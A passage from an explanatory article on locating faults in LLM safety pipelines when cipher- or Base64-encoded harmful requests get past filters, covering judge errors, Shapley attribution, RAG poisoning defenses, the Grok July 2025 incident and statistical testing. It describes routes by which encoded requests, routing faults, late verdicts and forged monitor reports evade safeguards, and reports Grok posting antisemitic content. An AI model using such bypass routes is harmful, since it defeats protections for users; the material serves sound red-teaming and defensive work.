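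The judge can distort such comparisons too. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and it refused to rate 240 of the 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 came from the main attack, and a second judge rated 152 of the 197 as harmful. Counting the unrated answers as harmless would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for the unprotected model and most of the safeguards. The guard model's rate would not have changed, because the guard model had blocked nearly all the attacks before they produced an answer to judge, so its advantage would have looked smaller than it was.

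An encoding comparison could have the same problem if the judge declines to rate harmful answers more often in plain text than in a cipher, or the reverse. Testers can avoid it by recording missing ratings separately and sending the unrated answers to a second judge or a person.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a way to divide credit when components affect one another. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. For a pipeline, imagine adding the components one at a time in every possible order and noting how much each adds when it arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

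φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, v(S) is the result with only the components in S switched on, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out component i. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper on a different subject, explains that the values add up to the total change and that a component that never makes a difference gets zero.

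In the invented example, an overlapping filter adds 80 blocks if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each filter's Shapley value is the average, 45. The decoder and the classifier each add nothing if they come first and 90 if they come second, so their values are also 45. But removing one of the overlapping filters would lose 10 blocks, while removing the decoder would lose all 90. Because the Shapley values are all equal, they would not help an operator decide which component most needs a backup.

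Real measurements show how much an average can hide. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building rules from a library in which an attacker has planted false documents. The system had three defenses: a source check that excludes documents not on an approved list, a graph check on a map of facts drawn from the documents, and an answer check that compares each answer with the cited evidence. The table shows the share of attacked questions that the system answered correctly, counting a refusal as wrong.

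| Defenses in place | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Source check | 86% |
| Graph check | 45% |
| Answer check | 5% |
| Source and graph checks | 84% |
| Source and answer checks | 19% |
| Graph and answer checks | 7% |
| All three | 17% |

The Shapley values are about +27 percentage points for the source check, 0 for the graph check and −52 for the answer check, which add up to the 25-point fall from 42% to 17%. The source check's effect ranged from +10 to +44 points depending on which other defenses were in place, so its Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of adding it to a particular system.

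The values also depend on which outcome the tester counts. The answer check scored badly because it withheld most answers, right or wrong. But its attack success rate looked excellent, because withholding an answer also keeps the attacker's false figure from reaching the user. Yingyan He recommends reporting refusals and accuracy on ordinary questions alongside every attack success rate.

An exact Shapley calculation for n components needs results for all 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra component doubles the number of combinations to test. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an AI agent, such as planning instructions, memory and access to tools, but measured performance rather than safety. A step in which the agent reviews its own work had a Shapley value close to zero on questions that required looking things up, but was clearly useful on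 school mathematics. On the lookup questions, adding this step to tool use made a small Llama model worse and a larger one better. If safety pipelines behave similarly, an operator who changes the main model would have to remeasure how much each filter contributes.

Shapley values also require a choice about what "off" means. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaces each module of an agent with a default version instead of deleting it, which gives 16 working combinations of four modules. The values then measure improvement over the defaults, so they could change if the defaults did. Replacement suits a safety pipeline better than deletion does, because some combinations would not work with components deleted. Without its orchestration layer, for example, a pipeline can't pass a request to the model, so there is no result to put into the formula.

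## How are faults in the orchestration layer found?

When the orchestration layer has a fault, the filters and the model can each pass their own tests while the whole product gives harmful answers. The operator can't switch this layer off and compare the results, so they have to find the fault by examining what the software passed from one part to the next.

### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the gardening app sends any message longer than 1,000 characters to a route for summarizing documents, and the developer of that route forgot to include the input filter. When a harmful request of 800 characters arrives in plain text, the filter blocks it. The same request is about 1,070 characters long in Base64, so the app sends it to the summarizing route, where the model answers it. A tester would probably conclude that the filter can't decode Base64, although the filter never received the encoded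 text.

The software can also fail to enforce a verdict. Encoded text often breaks into more tokens, the small units of text that language models process, so a filter may take longer to check it. If the software waits two seconds for a verdict and then treats the request as safe, every encoded request may get through even though the filter eventually flags it.

A third kind of fault is a wrongly assembled prompt. Some encodings use characters that a prompt template treats as commands, and a stray command could cut off the operator's safety instructions. The model would then answer more of the encoded requests, and the tester would blame the model's training.

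Finally, the software may not check a tool's output. If the model passes an encoded message to a decoding tool, the tool returns plain text that the input filter would have blocked. But many systems check only what the user typed, so the decoded text goes straight into the model's prompt. Investigators then wrongly blame the filter for missing a cipher.

In each example the plain and encoded requests do get different results, but the difference is attributed to the wrong part. The formula for the attack success rate has terms only for the filters and the model, so a skipped or late filter shows up as a lower f, and missing instructions show up as a lower r. ECSO runs its second check only when a request includes an image, which is a real case of software reacting to the form of a request.

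Other orchestration faults affect plain and encoded requests alike. If the software drops the safety instructions from every prompt, both versions of a request get more harmful answers. The comparison may then show no difference between them, and the fault looks like poor model training.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, wrote the next day that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). His explanation suggested a weakness in the model, but a few days later xAI published a statement attributing the fault elsewhere. Engadget quotes much of the statement, and a web page titled *groks instructies* reproduces more of it.

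According to the statement, an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to receive. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". The update stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on the afternoon of July 8.

xAI then ran ablations and other experiments on the added text to find the lines responsible, and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok repeat the hostile views already in a thread when it should have refused.

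The best evidence for this account is xAI's report that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If those services used the same model without the added lines, the model alone can't explain the behavior. xAI also says it replayed simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the abusive posts, and that the problem was gone after it deleted the lines. But all of this evidence comes from xAI, and its statement includes no figures for how Grok behaved with and without each line.

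The evidence also doesn't rule out a fault in the model. None of the three lines is an instruction to praise Hitler, and xAI says they led Grok to ignore its core values. The code update is the cause if the cause is defined by the earliest repair that would have prevented the harm, but a model with firmer training might have refused even with the lines in its prompt.

xAI describes extensive testing before it connects a new model to the bot, first of the model alone and then of the whole system. The July update changed the code around the model, and the statement doesn't say whether that update went through the same tests. An encoding comparison during the 16 hours would not have helped much, because plain and encoded posts would both have received the extra lines. A log of the complete prompts would have shown them immediately.

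### Filters that receive too little

The orchestration layer also decides what a filter reads. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested what happens when a filter sees an AI agent's proposed action but not the situation around it. They wrote 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, a process on a file server is writing an unusual amount of data. Usually this is the nightly archiving job, and the agent should make a note and wait for a human. In the altered version, a monitor reports that the process has scrambled more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds, so waiting is harmful and the agent should stop the process at once.

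Three filters received only the proposed action. A fourth also received the current state of the system, including the monitor's report.

| Filter | Harmful actions caught in the 24 scenarios | Openly destructive actions caught | Correct actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns, action only | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4, action only | 0 of 24 | 3 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Language model with a fixed policy, action only | 0 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 24 |
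| Language model, action and state | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

The zeros don't mean that the first three filters are bad classifiers, because nothing in the words "Log and wait for review" suggests harm. Choi and Kwon chose actions that look safe in isolation, so the scenarios can't show how often such cases occur in practice. They describe the fourth filter as an upper bound because it received exactly the information that made each action harmful.

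They do show which repair would work. An operator who replaced Llama Guard 4 with the fixed-policy model would still miss all 24 harmful actions and would also block six correct ones. Retraining can't teach a filter to recognize a danger that its read doesn't contain, so the operator has to change the software that prepares the read.

A filter that sees the state of a system as well as the action depends on the monitors and sensors that report that state. An attacker who could forge a monitor's report might mislead the filter, a risk it didn't face when it saw only the action.

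The words that the software puts around such a report can also matter. In a separate test, Choi and Kwon gave models 351 scenarios in which an update made the previously safe choice harmful. Among the scenarios they had answered correctly before the update, seven models kept the old choice 25.0% of the time on average. When an added instruction described the update as unverified, this rose to 44.4%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Some of the change is reasonable caution about an unverified claim. But if two products used Gemini and only one added that instruction, a tester who saw only their answers could easily conclude that they used very different models.

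### 150 production incidents

Little published data exists on how often the connecting software is at fault. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analyzed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components and sorted them into 23 failure modes. Of these incidents, 97 came from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies.

| Category | Incidents | Example |
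|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An outdated search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented facts based on irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | Data that changes format between two components |

The last two categories both concern software that connects components. This software accounts for at least 52 incidents, or 35%, and some of the tool failures may belong in that count too.

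Paul and Nandy call orchestration failures the hardest to diagnose. They support this with an anecdote about a retry loop that cost $2,400 over a weekend, not with diagnosis times for each category. They also included only incidents with a documented root cause, so their collection may leave out the failures that were hardest to diagnose.

Their evidence on detection is more informative. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed every health check but was wrong. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for representing the meaning of documents, but the software kept using the old model for users' questions. The search component still returned documents, most of them presumably irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them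 for nine days until a user complained. Someone who examined only the answers would probably have blamed the language model.

Safety failures are likely to be silent in the same way, since software processes a harmful answer like any other response. But the collection contains few of them. Only three of the failure modes that Paul and Nandy name are plainly about security or safety: planted instructions in retrieved text, manipulation of context to get past safeguards, and tools that gain excessive permissions. Together they cover 18 incidents.

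Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, including a router, a search component, a language model and an orchestrator. They introduced one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran each scenario 100 times with and without protective measures. Checks on the data passed between components caught 73% of silent failures. Strict rules about the format of that data prevented 92% of integration failures. With a "circuit breaker", which stops calling a component after repeated errors and supplies a fallback response, a fault reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8.

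With three or more measures in place, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average instead of 28.7. Paul and Nandy admit that the comparison favors the protections, because the unprotected system lacked even the ordinary retry rules that many teams use. They also knew where each fault was, so the experiment measures how well the protections contain a fault and doesn't test whether an engineer could find an unknown one.

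Checks between components can help locate a fault. If a check on the search results fails, the problem arose before the language model received them. In the test system, this check required an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved documents. In the nine-day incident, the average had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, so a similar check would probably have detected the problem on the first day.

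Circuit breakers need more care in a safety pipeline. If a filter fails repeatedly and the breaker's fallback response is "safe", the breaker lets inputs reach the model unfiltered.

### Failure attribution in teams of agents

In a team of AI agents, one misrouted message or wrong tool call can set off further errors that hide where the trouble began, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, point out in a survey of the field. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search. Much of this work starts from the May 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced a dataset called Who&When. The paper's condition for a decisive error has a simple mathematical form:

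Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here τ is the record of the failed run, and τ′ is the run that would have followed if one agent had acted correctly at one step. Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive agent is the one that acted at the decisive step.

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling them, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Although the definition is causal, the experts worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems with the suspected step corrected, so the labels are their opinions about what would have happened.

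The researchers gave a language model the log of each failure and tried three methods:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first decisive mistake it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half.

At best, the methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. On the only system designed by hand, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

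Some of this is due to missing information, because the logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers using such logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and tool records, along with working copies of the systems. They also tried using an AI agent that searches the trace for relevant parts, and a version that can also rerun the system from a suspected step.

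The table compares these results with those for a third collection of failures, from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). ASCon and StepFinder were trained specifically for attribution, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a general model that received only instructions.

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| TraceElephant | Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
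| TraceElephant | All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| TraceElephant | Agent searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Agent searches and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| ASCon's test set | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| ASCon's test set | StepFinder | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| ASCon's test set | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

In the TraceElephant tests, removing the inputs from the trace lowered the searching agent's accuracy on steps from 30% to 19%. This matters for the orchestration layer because a wrongly assembled prompt may appear only in the model's input. A log of Grok's posts, for example, would not have included the lines that xAI's code added to Grok's prompt. Rerunning the system added only 3 points to accuracy.

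ASCon's higher scores come from a different set of failures, so they don't mean the problem is nearly solved. A trained model may do worse on systems unlike those it learned from, and even within that set of failures, ASCon found the right step in 75% of mathematics failures but only 53% of coding failures.

On Who&When itself, the best step-level results now come from EMFA, introduced in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the information that led to it. A language model marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same work without progress. EMFA keeps at most four suspects. For each one, a language model judges whether a small correction would have rescued the run, but EMFA doesn't rerun anything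 to check. EMFA beat the previous best results by 3.45 percentage points on the hand-designed system and 4.40 on the others.

### From task failures to safety failures

Most of this research concerns wrong answers to questions and failed software repairs, not harmful answers. Correcting one step and checking whether the outcome changes works equally well for safety, and the need to record inputs is the same. A simple safety pipeline has far fewer steps than a long collaboration between agents, so an operator can often rerun a request, correcting each step in turn.

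Sometimes correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the failure. Which step is counted as the fault matters more in a layered pipeline, however, and the benchmarks use different rules. Who&When selects the earliest such step. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a later step if the component there was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Suppose the model writes a harmful answer and the output filter passes it. The model is at fault under the first rule, and the filter is at fault under the second. The same attribution could therefore be marked correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

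In Who&When, every step belongs to an agent, so the right answer is always an agent. Code that loses a message between two agents takes no step of its own, so it can't be the answer. A method trained on these labels would have to attribute the failure to one of the agents. Encoding comparisons have a similar problem when the tester's only categories are the filter and the model.

TraceElephant is better in this respect because it also counts functional modules, such as those for orchestration and tool use, as possible sources of failure. But its traces come from software that intercepts calls to language models and the tool use that follows, so a routing decision in ordinary code may leave no record except its effect on the next input. The benchmark also supplies the system's code, so a careful investigator could still work out what happened.

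### Comparing two versions of the same software

Below the orchestration layer, another layer of software runs the model's calculations on a server. Faults there can make a sound model look defective, or a sound filter if the filter is also a language model. In one case, a fault in the serving program vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30% without any error message. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was limiting which earlier words every layer of the model could use, when only some layers should have been limited.

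Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, automated the search for such faults. Their system, also called EKKA, runs the same model on the same input in two programs, the suspect one and a slower one that developers trust. AI agents work out which parts of the two programs correspond and convert their intermediate results to a common format. EKKA then calculates an error ratio for each pair of parts:

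R = ‖T − F‖ ÷ (‖L − F‖ + ε)

T is the suspect program's result. L and F are the trusted program's results, L at the same numerical precision as T and F at full precision. The bars measure the size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Two correct programs rarely give identical results, because each rounds a little differently. Dividing by the trusted program's rounding error allows for this, so R stays near 1 if the suspect part works properly.

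In an illustration based on the Gemma fault, the ratio was 0.83, 1.05 and 1.02 for the first three parts, then 12.78 for the attention step, where the model combines information from different words. It stayed high afterward. EKKA looks for the first part where the ratio rises and stays high, which here is the attention step. Gu and colleagues found ratios of at least 3.13 in faulty parts across their tests, while nearly all sound parts stayed below 1.5.

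On 17 real faults, EKKA identified the faulty part in 80% of single attempts. For 88% of the faults, it succeeded at least once in five attempts. It could list up to three possible parts per attempt, which makes the task somewhat easier. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Developers also confirmed four diagnoses of faults that were still open at the time.

Gu and colleagues can locate a fault with this comparison because they use the same input in both runs, see every intermediate result, and have a trusted program that shows what each result should be. Since the input is identical, any real difference must come from the software. An outside tester who sends plain and encoded requests changes the input, sees only the final answer, and has no reference for how a filter or model should process the encoded version.

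Gu and colleagues say that EKKA is less suitable for faults in how a serving program schedules its work, because these may not produce the same difference on every run. A safety pipeline would have a similar problem if a verdict sometimes arrived too late. Prompt assembly is usually more predictable, and its output can be compared with that of the previous release. If xAI had run stored posts through the versions of its code from before and after the July update and compared the resulting prompts, the added instructions would have been the first difference. This method would not reveal a rule that had been wrong from the start, because both releases would contain it.

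## How would a sound diagnosis be carried out?

The team that runs a safety pipeline can see every intermediate result and can rerun a request with one part changed. A sound diagnosis uses both abilities, but it starts with the logs because they sometimes show which part failed without anyone having to alter the system.

### Five steps

1. Log every part's read and verdict. For each request, the team records the exact text or image that each part received, the verdict it returned, when the verdict arrived and what the orchestration layer did with it. This rules out a filter that the software never called, a late or unenforced verdict, and an inflated read.
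2. Send the requests in pairs. The team encodes each harmful request once, checks that it decodes to the original, and sends both forms at about the same time with the same settings. A difference in results then can't come from one set containing harder requests.
3. Add benign controls in the same encoding. These rule out a system that refuses everything in that encoding, harmful or not.
4. Measure decode rates. This separates a model that declines a request from one that can't read it. For a filter that returns only a verdict, the rate may stay unknown.
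5. Substitute or repair one part at a time and rerun the pairs. This rules out an apparent change in one part that really comes from an earlier part passing on different requests.

The log needs the full text of each read because a label for the test condition can mislead. Zhang and colleagues, who calculated the filter's share, found that their records described different experiments identically. In some, for example, the request appeared only in a picture, and in others it appeared in the text as well. When they compared these tests, some attack success rates seemed to have shifted by 43 to 51 percentage points between days. When they compared only matching tests, the largest shift was 10 points.

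Encoding each request only once matters most when a language model does the encoding, since it may write a different version each time.

### An example with 200 requests

Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests through its pipeline, first in plain text and then in a cipher. The numbers are invented, scaled down from the earlier example of a blind filter and half decoding.

| Outcome | Plain text | Cipher |
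|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks the request | 180 | 0 |
| Model fails to decode it | 0 | 100 |
| Model refuses it | 16 | 80 |
| Output filter blocks the answer | 2 | 10 |
| Harmful answer reaches the user | 2 | 10 |

According to the logs, the input filter received the ciphertext each time and promptly returned "safe", and the software acted on that result, so the orchestration layer worked correctly. The model answers most of the harmless enciphered requests that it can decode, so it isn't refusing requests just because they are enciphered. It can restate about half of the harmless requests, which is consistent with its failure to decode 100 of the harmful ones.

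The input filter's block rate fell from 90% to zero. The other two safeguards seem unaffected. In each form, the model refused 80% of the requests it received and decoded (16 of 20 and 80 of 100), and the output filter blocked half of the harmful answers. These results are not enough to blame the input filter alone.

But only 20 plain-text requests got past the input filter to the model, and only four harmful answers reached the output filter. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 92% for the model's refusal rate and 15% to 85% for the output filter's block rate. The 20 requests that the input filter missed may also be unusual.

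The fifth step deals with both problems. The team sets the input filter to return "safe" for every request and sends the plain requests again, so the model receives all 200. If the model refuses about 160, its refusal rate is about 80%, as it was in cipher, and the cipher has probably not weakened its refusals. If it refuses 190, its refusal rate is 95% in plain text and 80% in cipher, and the system has a second fault that the filter had masked. The team should confirm the result by comparing the plain and encoded forms of the 100 requests that the model decoded, since those may be easier or harder to refuse than the rest.

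### McNemar's test

The team also needs to know whether the rise from 2 harmful answers to 10 could be chance. McNemar's test answers this for paired results. The first step is to sort the 200 requests by what happened to each in both forms:

| | Harmful answer in cipher | No harmful answer in cipher |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer in plain text** | 1 | 1 |
| **No harmful answer in plain text** | 9 | 189 |

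In 190 pairs, both forms had the same outcome, so these pairs can't show which form is more dangerous. Of the other ten, called discordant pairs, nine led to harm only in cipher and one only in plain text.

If the form of a request made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, of which one has ten heads and ten have nine, so the chance of at least nine heads is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. The team doubles this figure because the cipher might instead have reduced harm, producing an equally uneven split in the other direction. The resulting p-value is about 0.02, which means a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50 if form made no difference.

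This is the exact version of the test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection, uses it because a common approximation is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. The audit also warns that a test for unpaired samples would be invalid for paired data and less likely to detect a real difference. Pairing helps because it controls for the difficulty of each item, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, points out.

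The team has to keep the result for each request, because the totals alone are not enough for the test. If both requests that caused harm in plain text had also caused harm in cipher, the split would have been 8 to 0 and p about 0.008. If neither had, the split would have been 10 to 2 and p about 0.04.

Trying many encodings makes a chance result more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, and 24 of their 54 comparisons remained significant. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, so a smallest p-value of 0.02 would be significant for a team that tried two ciphers but not for one that tried three.

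The same test can be applied to the input filter's verdicts, which split 180 to 0. Chance can't plausibly explain that split, however many ciphers the team tried. The verdicts are far stronger evidence than the final answers, because most of what the filter does never shows up in those answers.

### Comparing repairs

The team can use the measured rates to predict how many of the 200 enciphered requests would still get a harmful answer after each repair. For example, if the input filter were restored to 90%, they would expect 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 harmful answer.

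| Change to the system | Expected harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Input filter blocks 90% of requests | 1 |
| Output filter blocks 90% of harmful answers | 2 |
| Model refuses 95% of the requests it decodes | 2.5 |
| Model decodes every request, safeguards unchanged | 20 |

Restoring the input filter prevents the most harm, and it is the part the cipher affected. But a better output filter would bring the number down to 2, the same as in plain text, even though the cipher had no visible effect on the output filter. If a part is at fault whenever repairing it would have prevented the harm, all three parts are at fault.

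The ranking also depends on how well each repair works. An input filter that blocked only 75% of enciphered requests would leave 2.5 harmful answers, no better than retraining the model. So which part the team identifies as having failed depends partly on which repairs it considers and how well it expects them to work. The team can see from the logs which part behaved differently, but it still has to weigh the cost of each repair and how many harmless requests it would block.

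The last row shows the doubling described earlier, which happens when the team switches to a model that reads the cipher every time. That switch would also double the number left after each repair, to 2, 4 or 5. A team that plans to upgrade its model should therefore choose a repair strong enough for a model that decodes everything.

These predictions assume that the safeguards' misses are unrelated, which Karne's results make doubtful. The team can check this directly with paired records. It looks up the ten requests that got harmful answers in cipher and counts how many the input filter blocked in plain text. If the filter blocked nine, restoring it should leave one harmful answer, as predicted, but if it blocked only six, four would remain.

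### Judge error

A judge that makes more mistakes on encoded requests can produce the whole difference by itself. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successful. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

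Suppose the true rate in the team's test is 1% in both forms, and the judge recognizes every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 4% of the failed attacks in cipher. The measured rate in cipher is then 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99, or about 5%, which matches the rise the team observed. That takes only eight mistakes, and the judge had many chances to make them on the model's confused replies to the 100 requests it couldn't decode.

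Automatic judges often mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. Judges would do better on a full set of answers, because the selection leaves out all the obvious refusals. But a tester who counts successful attacks relies on the same kind of answers, those that a judge has flagged as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes many attempts with random character changes had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

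Using several judges may not help, because the judges in that study were sometimes unanimous and wrong. Zhang and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they gave the same stored answers to four judges. All four agreed on which condition was safer, even though the attack success rates differed between judges by a factor of two to four.

If people label a sample of answers, a tester can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

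corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the true positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. If the measured rate is 5%, the specificity is 96% and the sensitivity is 100%, the corrected rate is about 1%.

The team needs separate labeled samples for plain and encoded requests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one correction for two models can make the more accurate model look worse. This happened on a set of biology questions where the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. The team in the example has only 12 harmful answers, so people can read all of them, along with a sample of the answers that the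 judge passed.

### Counting attempts

The two rates also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack was scored on the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

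A comparison overstates the effect of encoding if the tester tries each request in five ciphers, counts any harmful answer as a success, and sends the plain version only once. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the success rate is 1% for plain requests and 4.9% for encoded ones. A fair test would also send the plain version five times.

### Repeated runs and changing systems

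*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much answers vary between runs by sending 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The judge's rating of the answer changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of ratings changed over five runs. One reason is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the other requests can slightly alter the calculation (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

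McNemar's test already allows for random changes like these. If the form of a request makes no difference, random changes are equally likely to add discordant pairs in either direction. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical tests, up to 28 of 100 verdicts changed, but the attack success rate moved by at most 7 points because many of the changes canceled out. Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Repeats make each request's result more reliable but don't add new pairs, so 200 requests sent five times each still count as 200 requests.

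Because the team tested the plain and enciphered requests on different days, a change between those days could affect one form more than the other, and the test can't allow for that. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 tests on different days with the same settings, and the attack success rates differed by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2. The 4-point rise in the example is well within that range, so the team should alternate plain and enciphered requests in one session.

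Hosted models and the software around them can also change without notice. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that a provider may change a safety classifier, a system prompt or a routing rule while the model itself stays the same. They also found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Many providers offer names tied to a fixed version of a model, which are safer for testing, but the filters may still change.

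Chauvin's team developed a cheap way to detect changes in a hosted model. They repeatedly send it the letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. But many services don't reveal the probabilities, and the method would probably miss a change to a separate filter, since the model would still assign the same probabilities.

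A pipeline team should keep a small set of plain and encoded requests with known results, and send them before and after each test. If the two sets of results differ, the team should discard the test and run it again. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a related check for companies that build on hosted models, in which software automatically tests each update and blocks it if it falls below set safety and performance standards.

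### An auditor without logs

An outside auditor can send requests in pairs, add benign controls, test how well the system restates encoded text, and check the judge. The auditor needs the operator's help to log how each part of the pipeline reads a request and to change one part at a time.

In the example, the auditor would see 198 refusals and 2 harmful answers in plain text, and 90 refusals, 100 confused replies and 10 harmful answers in cipher. The McNemar test gives the same p-value as before because it uses only the final outcomes.

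The model must have written the confused replies, so at least 110 of the enciphered requests got past any input filter. But the auditor doesn't know how many plain requests the filter blocked. A system with no filters would produce the same results if its model refused 99% of plain requests and 90% of the enciphered ones it could decode. In that system, the fault would be in the model's training.

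Stop codes, or the differences in timing and style that Hackett and Garraghan used, may help an auditor tell filter blocks from model refusals. Without them, the auditor could easily credit the wrong part. When Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests disguised as programming tasks, 82% to 93% of the responses came back empty. They attributed this to a filter in Anthropic's API and left those results out of their main analysis. An auditor who assumed that the model had refused would have overestimated how well its safety training worked.

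Some models are available from more than one company, and comparing those services is a rough substitute for switching a filter off. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. An auditor could send the same pairs to both services. A difference would suggest that Azure's filter affects the results, though the services may also differ in ways that neither company discloses.

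Auditors face contractual limits as well. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they access is the one described in the provider's safety evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

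An auditor's conclusion should therefore describe the whole system on the day of the test and leave the faulty part open. For the example, it could read:

> On the test date, the public API gave harmful answers to 10 of 200 harmful requests in this cipher and to 2 of the same 200 requests in plain text (exact McNemar test, p = 0.02). The system was less safe against the cipher than against plain text. We could not determine whether the cause was a filter, the model or the software connecting them.

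The team with the logs could replace the last sentence with a statement that the input filter blocked 180 of the plain requests and none of the enciphered ones. If the team also recommends repairing the input filter, it should say which other repairs it considered and how many harmful answers it expects to remain after each.
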